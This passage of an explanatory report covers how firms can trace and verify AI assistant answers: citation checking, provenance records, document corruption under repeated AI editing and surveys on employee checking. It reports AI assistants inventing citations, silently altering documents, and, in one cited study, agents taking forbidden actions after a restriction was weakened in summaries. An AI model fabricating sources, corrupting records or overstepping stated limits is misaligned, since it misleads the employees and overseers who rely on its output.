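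Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the words the model had learned best. If the model predicts a word with probability $p$, the usual calculation multiplies that word's contribution by $1-p$. Once the model has learned to predict "£210", the most important word in the document, with 99% probability, that word gets only 1% of its full weight and the rest of the text outweighs it. When they removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Ordinary keyword search also did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

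Other developers build tracing into training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a model that learns to output a tag for the dataset behind an answer. In a firm, such a tag might identify the collection of travel policies but not the particular amendment behind the answer. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling-8B, which can show the training data that an output most resembles, though resemblance doesn't prove that the data caused the output.

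These methods can help an engineer investigate a wrong answer, but they are a poor substitute for a citation an employee can check. A firm that needs sources should keep its facts in documents the assistant retrieves. If it has already fine-tuned a model, searching the training documents for the claim is an easy way to find text that supports it, even if that text didn't cause the model's answer.

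### Bloomberg's pilot

Retrieval gives the assistant something to cite, but the citations still need checking. Bloomberg, the financial data company, learned this from the month-long pilot described in *EvidenT*. Fifty-five employees in roles such as support, operations and compliance put about 4,000 questions to an ordinary RAG assistant, whose model Bloomberg does not name. Users liked the fluent answers but ran into three problems with the sources:

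- The assistant invented plausible web addresses that were not among the retrieved documents.
- It cited real documents that didn't contain the relevant text, which is citation drift.
- Even when it cited the right document, users could have trouble finding the passage in a long, badly organised file.

Bloomberg's engineers then built a system that checks the evidence before the model writes the answer. It sends the question to the firm's separate document stores, each of which uses its own search engine. A language model copies out relevant passages word for word and gives the address of each. Ordinary software then compares every passage with the document that the model named, by working out what share of the passage's five-word sequences also occur in the document:

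$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{five-word sequences found in both}}{\text{five-word sequences in the passage}}$$

If the overlap is above 0.7, the software keeps the passage. If it is lower but above zero, the software trims the passage to the part that matches. If there is no overlap, the software looks for the text in the other retrieved documents. If it finds the text, it corrects the address; otherwise it discards the passage.

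A second call to the language model writes the answer using only the surviving passages. Each citation links to the exact text, which the interface highlights in the document. The whole process takes about 12 seconds, compared with 10 for the ordinary assistant.

The engineers tested the system on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two open-weight models from 2024. Subject experts had identified documents sufficient to answer each question.

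| Method | 8B model: cites an approved document | 8B model: invents a citation | 70B model: cites an approved document | 70B model: invents a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to cite sources | 52% | 31% | 73% | 18% |
| Instruction to cite every sentence | 47% | 54% | 71% | 23% |
| EvidenT | 77% | 0% | 93% | 0% |

Telling the smaller model to cite a source for every sentence raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 31% to 54%. A firm that simply demands more citations may therefore get more invented ones.

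The improvement with EvidenT is large, but the first measure, which Bloomberg calls groundedness, is lenient. An answer passes if it cites at least one approved document, so it could pass with one good citation and nine unsupported claims. The measure can also be too harsh, because the experts didn't list every suitable document. The second measure checks only that each cited address was among the retrieved documents, so a citation to an irrelevant one would pass. Newer models probably invent fewer addresses, so the system would have less to correct.

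The checks showed that the larger model gave the wrong address for 13.5% of passages, and the software found the right one among the other retrieved documents. Filtering cut the share of partly unsupported passages from 10.7% to 0.6% and kept at least part of 91% of passages.

Bloomberg has since run the system for five months with more than 200 users. Positive ratings were 28% higher, in relative terms, than for the ordinary assistant, and 90% of users kept using it. The engineers caution that other features of the product may have contributed. The ratings also don't measure how many people opened the highlighted text.

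### What the overlap check misses

Suppose the amendment contains this 12-word sentence: "From January 2026 the hotel limit for all trips is now £210." The model copies it but changes the last figure to £310. The passage has $12-5+1=8$ sequences of five words, and only the last one includes the figure. The other seven still match, so the overlap is

$$\frac{7}{8}=0.875$$

This is above 0.7, so the software keeps the altered passage and the second model call can use £310 in the answer.

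An error in the middle of the sentence is easier to catch because it affects more sequences. Changing "limit", the sixth word, breaks five of the eight and reduces the overlap to 0.375. Longer passages lose this protection. One changed word can break at most five sequences, so in a passage of $L$ words with no repeated sequences, the overlap is at least

$$1-\frac{5}{L-4}$$

At 21 words this comes to about 0.706, so a passage of 21 words or more will pass even if any single word is changed, including a figure, a name or a "not".

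Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. At 0.9, Bloomberg's filter would catch the £310 error, but any one word in a 55-word passage could still be changed. The share of passages that passed the filter also fell to 81%. A safer method would be for the software to find the matching place in the document and copy the original text, so that the model's version never reaches the next step. A separate check on every figure and date would also work.

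Bloomberg's software makes this comparison before the model writes the final answer, and the last stage only tidies the result. The model could still misstate a passage that was copied exactly. A reader can catch such an error by checking the finished answer against the highlighted text, but the software does not do this check.

### A full record of one answer

Even a perfect link to a passage doesn't show how the passage came to be there. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, describes a general way to record that history. The model has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or software program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

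Suppose the assistant answers the hotel question in full, with "£210, or £250 for that client". A record of that answer might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Type | Links to other parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy (£180) | Entity | Attributed to the finance department |
| 2026 amendment (£210) | Entity | Revision of the 2024 policy; produced by the finance review |
| Chat message (£250 for one client) | Entity | Attributed to the colleague who wrote it |
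| Finance review, with dates | Activity | Used the 2024 policy and hotel prices; associated with the finance director |
| Answering the question, with the time | Activity | Used the question, the instructions and all three texts |
| Finance director | Agent | Delegated authority over this client's trips to the colleague |
| Colleague | Agent | Acted on behalf of the finance director |
| Company assistant, with model version | Agent | Associated with answering the question |
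| The answer | Entity | Produced by answering the question; derived from the amendment and the message |

Whether the £250 exception is valid depends on the link between the colleague and the finance director. If nobody can establish that link, the record at least shows what the employee needs to ask. A citation to the chat message would show only that somebody had typed the figure.

The record also separates use from derivation. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, a log can prove that the software gave the model the 2024 policy, but not that the policy affected the answer. The W3C standard does not specify how to establish derivation, so a firm would need something like the substitution test of Abbas and colleagues. Without such a test, it should record the amendment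 as used and as supporting the answer, but not say what caused the answer.

Entities in the W3C model have some fixed features, so it makes sense to record each edited version of a policy as a new entity. An ordinary link to the travel policy opens the current file, which may differ from what the assistant retrieved in March. To check a disputed answer months later, a firm needs the version number or a saved copy of the passage.

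Software can automatically log most of the answering step, including the time, the model version and the passages used. It can't log a conversation in which the finance director agreed to an exception, so somebody has to write that down. A firm could reasonably keep a full record for questions about contracts, safety procedures or anything an auditor might examine, though doing so for every question about hotel limits would be excessive. The firm should also note which texts an AI tool wrote, since the listed author may not be the source of their content.

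### Answers from many sources

Bloomberg's engineers designed their system for answers that stay close to the documents' wording, and say it isn't meant for synthesis or heavy paraphrase. But employees often ask an assistant to combine information from different sources. The answer "£210, or £250 for that client" needs two sources, and if both links come at the end of the sentence, the reader can't tell which link supports which figure. Putting each link right after its figure solves the problem in this example.

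An answer is harder to trace when no single document contains it. Suppose an employee asks whether hotel costs have risen faster in Paris than in Berlin, and the assistant works out the answer from 300 expense claims. The result depends on all the claims and a calculation, so to make it traceable, the assistant would have to list the claims, show the calculation and state what it left out. A link to one typical claim would correctly cite a real document but would barely help anyone check the answer.

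Statements that something doesn't exist have a similar problem. If the assistant answers that there are no other exceptions to the hotel limit, the best evidence is a record of where it searched and which files it couldn't open.

*VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that uses an entailment model to test each statement in a synthesis against several passages, and discards any statement they don't support, alone or in combination. This method can handle paraphrase, which matching five-word sequences can't. But Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models can miss a changed date, and Bloomberg's engineers rejected them partly because they are trained on general text, which differs from a firm's technical documents. A firm could use both methods, with exact matching for figures and names and an entailment model for the reasoning that connects them.

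Small models are also poor at citing a complete set of sources. Van Dort and Heuss tested Llama 3.1 8B on 6,808 questions that each required several documents, and it cited exactly the right set in only 0.1% of cases. Strengthening the internal components they had linked to citing raised this to 2.4%. The scoring missed some citations in an unexpected format, and larger models would probably do much better. But the unadjusted model answered 55% of the questions correctly, so a correct answer is weak evidence that its list of sources is complete.

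### Credit to the people who knew

W3C lists crediting originators among the purposes of provenance. In a firm, credit affects promotion and pay, and also helps colleagues know whom to ask next time. But the author of a document is often not the person whose knowledge it contains. For example, an assistant that cites meeting minutes credits the note-taker, although an engineer may have explained the fault the minutes describe. The W3C model can record both people with different roles if someone noted who contributed what.

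Credit is harder to assign once a model has combined many people's work. The customer-support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied learned from the best agents' chats, but a suggested reply could reflect hundreds of conversations. Sindlinger and colleagues mention that methods for tracing training data could be used to assign credit and compensation. The results so far are a poor basis for pay. When 50 documents repeated the same fact in Yu and colleagues' test, the tracing method TRAK missed more than nine in ten of the relevant documents. Even perfect tracing would only identify the documents that taught the model, so an employee who copied a colleague's tip into ten support tickets might get more credit than the colleague who discovered it.

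A firm can give credit more reliably by recording each contributor before the knowledge reaches the model. If an engineer works out how to fix a recurring fault, the entry in the knowledge base can name the engineer and the date, and the assistant can show both whenever it retrieves the entry.

Naming an expert can also mislead. If the assistant paraphrases the engineer's note and drops a condition, the engineer's name lends authority to advice they never gave. The interface should therefore put the name beside the engineer's own words and mark the paraphrase as the assistant's. Some experts may prefer not to be named, especially if it would bring them dozens of questions a week.

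## What repeated AI editing does to a firm's records

Write-back means saving AI-written text into the knowledge base, where later answers may draw on it. This happens when an assistant's meeting notes go into a shared folder, or when an employee has the assistant tidy a wiki page and saves the result. A paraphrase that drops a condition can do much more harm in the staff wiki than if only one employee reads it.

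Write-back can be useful because AI-written notes preserve decisions that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and generated pages can make old records easier to find, as Jeong and colleagues' pages did. But those pages linked to the original documents, and many AI summaries don't.

### The hotel exception after three rewritings

The £250 exception begins as a chat message in a thread about one client. Suppose an assistant rewrites that message three times, each time from the previous version.

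| Where the text is | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat thread | "250 is ok for them, as agreed" | Nothing yet |
| Meeting summary | "Hotels up to £250 for this client" | The mention of an agreement |
| Wiki page on client travel | "Hotels up to £250 for client visits" | Which client |
| Guide for new staff | "The hotel limit is £250" | Any sign of an exception |

The first rewrite is in some ways an improvement, because it mentions hotels and is therefore more likely to turn up in a search for the hotel limit. The second looks like harmless tidying. After the third, an employee who asks for the limit may get "£250" with a working link to a page that gives that figure. The guide is also newer than the 2026 amendment, so a system that ranks newer sources higher may place the guide above the amendment. If the search also returns the wiki page, the two pages appear to confirm each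 other, although both come from one message.

If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping the client's identity, all three keep it only $0.9^3\approx73\%$ of the time. A later rewrite can restore a lost identity only if the tool goes back to the chat thread.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar loss in invented office tasks. One model identified something that blocked the task, such as a missing security approval. A second model turned the finding into a summary or plan, and a third read that text and chose an action. After several rounds of compression, 97% of the texts had weakened or lost the restriction, and the third model chose a forbidden action in 32% of runs. In one example, the text still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. When the third model received the restriction unchanged, it never chose a forbidden action.

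Ordinary meeting notes probably lose less, because some of the set-ups added pressure, such as repeated assurances that the risk was low, and the researchers had told the third model that a mere caveat should not stop it. A light summary weakened the restriction in only 25% of cases, and no forbidden action followed. This is still a warning, because the record was damaged even though nothing had visibly gone wrong.

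AI tools can also keep too much old information. In *Accretive Editing* (Fuller, 2026), a software engineer describes replacing one service with another in a project and asking Claude to update the documentation. Claude named the new service but added that the project no longer supported the old one. A travel policy edited this way might say "£210, no longer £180", and a search could still find the old figure. This is one engineer's experience, but it shows why a firm needs to keep a document's history outside the document.

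### DELEGATE-52

The most detailed evidence on repeated editing comes from Microsoft Research. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of professional work, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 sets of files is built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and also includes related files that the model doesn't need.

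Experts would have needed a long time to write a correct answer for every edit, so the researchers used edits that a model can reverse. One task uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. The researchers call this pair of edits a round trip and count it as two interactions. They ran ten round trips in a row, each starting from the result of the last. Most sets had only five to ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier tasks.

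The score compares the document before and after. For each kind of document, software extracts the content as structured data and calculates a similarity between 0 and 1. For a recipe, the formula is

$$\mathrm{sim}=0.4\,S_{\text{ingredients}}+0.4\,S_{\text{steps}}+0.2\,S_{\text{tips}}$$

where each $S$ is the similarity of that part. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kg doesn't.

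Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the average score for the three best and for GPT-4o, an older model.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Over the 20 interactions, the three best models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 models lost about 50% on average. A model counted as ready for a kind of work if it still scored at least 98% after the last interaction. Of the 52 kinds of work, Python code was the only one for which most models were ready (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.2, documents in natural prose fared somewhat worse than repetitive, structured ones, and most company policies are prose.

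Most of the damage came from a few large failures, not the steady wear that the averages suggest. In 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, the score fell by 10 points or more in at least one round trip, and such drops made up 86% of the model's total loss. The weakest models mainly deleted content, while the leading ones more often altered it. Alterations are harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

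Longer documents were damaged more. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's final score was 91% with documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% with documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files from the main test raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, so a search that returns fewer irrelevant files may also help protect the files that an assistant edits.

Four GPT models all did worse when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Their scores fell by an average of 6 points, with GPT-5.4's falling to 68.3%. A model that can run code can change one line without retyping the whole file, but the models still often wrote out files themselves. Working with tools also gave them two to five times as much text to process.

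### Why the losses slowed down

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip. If every later round trip had preserved the same share of what remained, the score after ten would have been

$$0.968^{10}\approx0.72$$

The measured score was 80.9%. The constant rate fits well at first, predicting 82.3% after six round trips, when the measured score was 83.9%. After that the score fell only slightly, and didn't fall at all between the ninth and tenth round trips.

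Gemini's losses probably slowed because the main test began to repeat tasks after five to ten round trips, which is about when the slowdown began. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single pair of edits ten times, it scored 87% at the end, compared with 67% when the edits varied. Gemini had not learned to be more careful, because every edit took place in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones.

An average can also flatten when the losses fall on only some of the documents. Suppose three quarters of documents never lose anything and the rest lose 12.8% of what remains on every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, as measured, and after ten it is

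$$0.75+0.25\times0.872^{10}\approx0.81$$

This almost exactly matches the measured score, although no document's rate of loss has changed. The split is invented, but the finding that a few large failures caused most of the damage suggests that something similar happened.

So the 80.9% shows that compounding the first loss would have overstated Gemini's total loss, but damage can continue after ten round trips. When Laban and colleagues continued to fifty, GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% after ten to 59%. Scores after one round trip also don't reliably predict which model will retain more accuracy over many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one, but after ten GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

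None of these figures is an estimate of how much a firm's travel policy loses in a year. Few people split a policy into pieces and reassemble it ten times, and correcting one number in it is a much smaller job.

### The researchers' clarifications and newer tests

Laban and colleagues made a similar point in May 2026, after the paper was widely discussed, in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. They report losses of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. The 19% to 34% range matches the five best models in the original table, so it isn't a new result.

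They also say that their basic tools don't represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage with automatic checks and software built for particular tasks. That is plausible, but they give no figures for any such product, and their employer sells one. The test was also lenient in some ways, because the documents were short and the instructions complete, whereas employees often give vague instructions about long files.

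The best current models would probably lose less than 25%. The final score in the test rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for a version of GPT-5.4 only 16 months newer, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

Errors still built up in a test from August 2026. *MT-Web2Code* (2026) had 13 leading coding agents make a series of changes to web pages. Quality stayed about the same throughout the series when every change started from a correct version of the page, but fell substantially when each agent had to build on its own earlier output. Tasks at each stage were similarly difficult, so the inherited errors are the likely cause. *WordEval* (2026), a November benchmark for editing Word documents, warns that high scores on controlled tasks don't imply safe behaviour over long workflows.

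### Whether search favours AI-written pages

A damaged page does more harm if the search keeps returning it, because the next summary will draw on it, and once somebody saves that summary, the error has two sources. Ryan Roslansky, the Microsoft executive in charge of Office and LinkedIn, complained of a "doom loop" at work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft EV President begs employees to stop sending him "AI slop"*. *微软高管示警：低质量AI冲击日常办公，已形成恶意循环* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Roslansky had used AI to summarise a document clearly written by AI, and that the summary offered nothing new.

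Such a loop would be stronger if search engines preferred AI-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 embedding models on 14 datasets that mix human-written passages with AI versions of the same content. They gave higher places in the top five more weight, then subtracted the AI-written share from the human-written share:

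$$\Delta=\text{human share}-\text{AI share}$$

Five of the models were trained on examples in which people had marked passages as relevant to a question. All five favoured AI-written text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. One of them, DRAGON, scored −0.083 on MS MARCO, a large set of web passages, meaning that AI-written text took about 54% of the weighted places. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models, which company assistants are probably more likely to use. One of these strongly favoured human writing on most datasets.

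The preference seems to come from training. On the MS MARCO dataset, a model called Contriever gave human-written passages 64% of the weighted places before it was trained on the dataset's labelled examples, and 51% afterwards. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) found a similar shift on two other datasets, and found that training on AI-written documents produced a pronounced preference for AI-written text. A firm that tunes its search engine on a wiki full of AI summaries could therefore strengthen the loop.

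Huang and colleagues think search models learn to use predictability as a shortcut for relevance, because the passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model. AI-written text also tends to be more predictable. But the correlation between predictability and search score was tiny, at most 0.033 in size, and Xion and Nejdl found little support for this explanation. Huang and colleagues still reduced the preference for AI-written text by choosing training examples that differed less in style and by removing the part of the embedding that reflected the difference.

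*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites earlier work that found no consistent preference in keyword search. A company assistant that combines keyword and embedding search may therefore have a weaker preference than the embedding tests suggest, or none. These experiments used public datasets and AI versions meant to keep the original meaning, so they didn't test whether a company's search engine prefers a page that has lost a condition.

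AI-written pages can crowd out an original even without any such preference. If one original and nine AI-written restatements score equally well, and the system passes five of the ten to the model at random, the original is left out half the time.

### Models trained on model output

AI models may also get worse when they are trained on AI-generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. The output got worse over the generations, and the models lost rare content first. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

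Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to the old. In a simple statistical model (linear regression), the error after $n$ generations is proportional to

$$n\ \text{ if new data replace the old,}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^{2}}<\frac{\pi^{2}}{6}\ \text{ if they accumulate}$$

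After ten generations, the error is ten times its starting level if new data replaces the old, but only about 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it can never exceed about 1.64 times. In experiments with language models, accumulation also prevented the collapse. The two papers are compatible, since Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping some original data helped.

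These experiments changed the weights of models, which retrieval doesn't do, so the early loss of rare content in them doesn't show that a retrieval tool would lose the exception for one client. The nearest business case is a tool that a firm retrains on the tool's own suggestions, such as the customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Its newer version helped about as much as the earlier one.

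Keeping the originals is also less of a safeguard in a knowledge base than in training. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, the old data influence the result in every generation. An assistant may read only a few passages, and if its search returns the guide with the £250 limit but not the amendment, the amendment has no effect on the answer. For company records, there is good evidence that AI tools can damage documents when they edit them repeatedly. The complete loop, in which a firm's answers get worse because its assistant reads its own earlier output, is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

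### Protecting the records

A firm can keep every original where AI tools can't change it, have the assistant edit a copy, and base each new summary on the original instead of the previous summary. If each rewriting has a 90% chance of keeping the client's identity, a third page made this way still has a 90% chance, compared with 73% if each page were based on the last. The results of *MT-Web2Code* support this approach. For a meeting, the original is the recording or transcript. If the firm has to delete it for privacy reasons, someone who was there should first confirm the decisions in the notes.

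Version control stores every version of a document with its date and editor, and shows which words each edit added or removed. It also keeps the old hotel limit in the document's history, so the policy itself can state only the current one. Comparing versions works well when the assistant changes one line, but if it rewrites the whole page, the comparison marks almost everything as new and a wrong figure is easy to miss. Employees should therefore ask for the smallest edit that does the job.

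Software can make some of the checks by listing the figures, dates and names before and after an edit and holding back any version with an unexplained difference. Because a few large failures caused most of the loss in DELEGATE-52, restoring the last good version after each one could prevent much of the damage. *DocOps* (2026), another document-editing benchmark, tested its checking software on good documents that had been deliberately damaged in 180 ways. The software detected 174 of them, though some were easy cases, such as a missing file.

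Checking only the figures would miss the change from "this client" to "client visits", because the figure is still £250. Asking another model whether the meaning has changed is also unreliable. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well edited documents matched the originals, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with their own scores on the harder cases.

The wording of an exception can make it more likely to survive. Sun, Wang and colleagues repaired their weakened texts by adding back four things: an explicit instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. Adding all four cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero. In a related test, the instruction to stop was enough by itself, while adding only the condition left the rate at 73%. A firm might record the hotel exception as "£250 for this client only. Do not use for other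 clients; their limit is £210. Ask the finance director about changes."

Labels help readers and search engines tell AI-written text from originals. A useful label lists the tool, the date, the source documents and anyone who has checked the text. Every AI-written passage needs one. Employees can easily lose the label when they copy text into an email or a new file, so a missing label doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Labelled text can still be right, and an AI summary that the finance director has checked is better evidence than a colleague's guess.

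Finally, a firm can bar AI-written text from serving as the only evidence for an answer. The assistant may still use the new-staff guide, but it has to follow the links back to the chat message and cite that. It should also count pages with the same origin, such as the summary, the wiki page and the guide, as one source. If it finds no original, it should tell the employee. The rule needs an exception for decisions recorded only in AI-written notes. A sensible one is to treat the notes as an original once somebody with authority over the decision has approved them.

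## Whether employees check the answers

Even if a firm keeps its originals safe and labels its AI-written pages, its assistant will sometimes be wrong. An employee who reads "£180" can open the source, see that the policy dates from 2024 and look for a newer one, or can start looking for a room under £180 without checking.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI tool's wrong answer when a reasonable check would have revealed the error. If finance changed a limit in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, an employee could open every link the tool provided and still get the limit wrong. The fault then lies with the knowledge base, and the employee has not over-relied on the tool. Accepting a correct answer without checking it is not over-reliance either, though an employee with that habit will also accept wrong answers.

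Employees can reasonably trust a tool's answers without checking them when they have good evidence that it is reliable on that kind of question, and when a mistake would matter less than the time spent checking. Hardly anyone, for example, adds up a spreadsheet column by hand. But a year of correct answers about hotel spending limits is little evidence that an assistant reads contracts well.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. Psychologists studied it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, where people followed a wrong prompt even though the other instruments contradicted it. An employee shows the same bias if they remember an email announcing £210 but use £180 because the assistant gave that figure. People also over-rely on AI tools because they are in a hurry or don't know where to check the answer. A warning about bias won't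 help an employee who can't open the amendment.

Employees can also rely on the assistant too little, by rejecting correct answers or spending twenty minutes confirming an answer such as "£210". If a firm measured only over-reliance, an employee who never used the assistant would score best.

### Chatbot errors and careless use

*Beware of botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024) argues that chatbots predict responses without knowing what they mean, and so can produce coherent text that is inaccurate or invented. The paper calls such text botshit once people use it uncritically. By this definition, a wrong chatbot answer of "£180" becomes botshit when an employee puts it in a travel budget without checking it.

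The point about prediction is weaker than it seems, because a system that predicts text can still be right 99% of the time, especially when the text it works from contains the answer. Only measured accuracy can show how much to rely on a chatbot. The point about use is stronger, because the same error rate can be harmless in one office and expensive in another, depending on how people use the tool.

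Hannigan and colleagues classify work with chatbots by how much the truth of a response matters and how easily someone can verify it. They call the four resulting modes of work authenticated, autonomous, automated and augmented. The risks of these modes are ignorance, miscalibration (trust that doesn't match the tool's reliability), routinisation and black boxing. The two dimensions are more useful to a firm than the labels, because staff can apply them to their own tasks. The table gives an office example of each combination.

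| Task for the assistant | Does truth matter much? | Is it easy to verify? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a supplier's bank details for a payment | Yes | Yes, by looking at the signed contract | Staff skip a one-minute check because the last hundred answers were right |
| Say whether any old contract lets a client cancel early | Yes | No, someone would have to read them all | Nobody can tell a sound answer from a plausible one |
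| Sort internal messages by topic | No | Yes, at a glance | Nobody looks any more, and small errors pile up |
| Suggest why a product sold badly, to start a discussion | No | No | A suggestion later appears in a report as a finding |

The contract question is the hardest to check because a full check means redoing the work. It is also the kind of job a firm would most like help with.

A task can also move to another row. Once somebody copies a suggested reason for poor sales into a report to the board, its truth matters a great deal. Claims in the same answer can also differ in how long they take to check. An employee can verify "The general limit is £210" in a moment, but could need all afternoon to verify "there are no other exceptions".

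### What people say about checking

*'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026), published by TechRadar in October 2026, carried the headline "barely any workers are verifying information given to them by AI". Rates of checking are much higher in other surveys, though they vary widely with the question.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest survey, questioning over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The most often quoted finding, from the university's announcement, is that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy.

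The full results, in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), are less alarming. The researchers asked employees who use AI how often they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The 66% includes everyone who did not answer "never", of whom 24% of employees answered "rarely" and 42% said sometimes or more often. On a separate question, 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. The remaining 44% is close to the 42% who at least sometimes skip the evaluation, so on both questions somewhat more than half of these employees said they usually check.

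The 56% figure for employees who have made mistakes at work because of AI needs the same care, because it includes 25% who said this had happened rarely.

Answers also varied by country. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025) found that 78% of respondents in China had at some point relied on AI output without evaluating it. The figure for New Zealand was 51%, according to their *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025). Part of the gap may reflect differences in how willing people are to admit to carelessness. The researchers warn that people may have under-reported it, although the survey was anonymous.

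The researchers also modelled which employees engage critically with AI, which includes verifying its output and considering its limitations. AI literacy was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.41. Trust in AI at work had a coefficient of −0.24, so employees who trusted AI more examined it less. The researchers take this as a warning against uncritical trust. Causation could also run the other way, because people who check a lot find more errors and may then trust the tool less. Good governance by the employer, such as monitoring AI systems, had a smaller positive coefficient of 0.11.

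KPMG sells advice on trustworthy AI, and the sponsors of most other surveys also have something to sell. Resume Now, which makes an AI tool for writing CVs, surveyed 1,012 employed Americans in December 2025. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 40% said they review AI output every time, 25% most of the time and 17% only when something seems off, while 18% said they usually trust it as it is. But 59% of the sample said they had not used AI tools for work. Either the percentages on reviewing cover only a few hundred people, or they include answers from many people who had never used AI at work.

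Engineers reported more checking. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes an Omni Calculator survey of about 400 engineering professionals and students. Nearly nine in ten said they verify outputs before relying on them, and only 6% said they trust AI results without hesitation. Engineers can often check a result by recalculating it, so much of their work is easy to verify. Omni Calculator runs a website of online calculators, so it benefits if people think chatbots are bad at arithmetic.

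Other surveys asked about attitudes. HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports a survey by the outsourcing company Connext, in which only 17% of 1,000 Americans who use AI at work said it can run with minimal human involvement, and 70% thought it reliable only with human review. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports another Resume Now survey, in which 97% of over 1,000 American workers said they rely on their own judgement or that of colleagues and managers before turning to AI. That is hard to reconcile with the MyIQ survey, where most regular AI users said they now take some questions to a chatbot instead of a colleague, although people can believe in human judgement and still ask the chatbot first.

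In research by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab, 40% of American workers said that colleagues had sent them "workslop" in the past month, meaning AI-generated content that looks good but does little to advance the task, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*. This suggests that many people pass on AI output without asking whether it is useful. The figure doesn't measure over-reliance, though, because a sender may have checked every fact in the content.

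### What people do

Experiments can show whether people catch errors, because researchers know which answers are wrong. In the best-known study of professionals, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results on one set of tasks, which included developing ideas for a new shoe.

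The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands to invest in. A spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but notes from staff interviews contained details that changed it. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The group that scored 60% had also received a short training session on using the tool.

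This was over-reliance in the strict sense, because the consultants had the interview notes and most of those who worked alone reached the right answer. Graders also rated the recommendations written with AI more highly, whether or not they were correct, so a manager who judged the work by its polish would have been misled too. Current models would probably solve that case, so the percentages are out of date, but a well-written mistake is hard to spot whether or not it comes from GPT-4.

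In a 2026 experiment reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no assistant, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. A faulty assistant still lowered accuracy in a later experiment, where the researchers paid for correct answers and told participants after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

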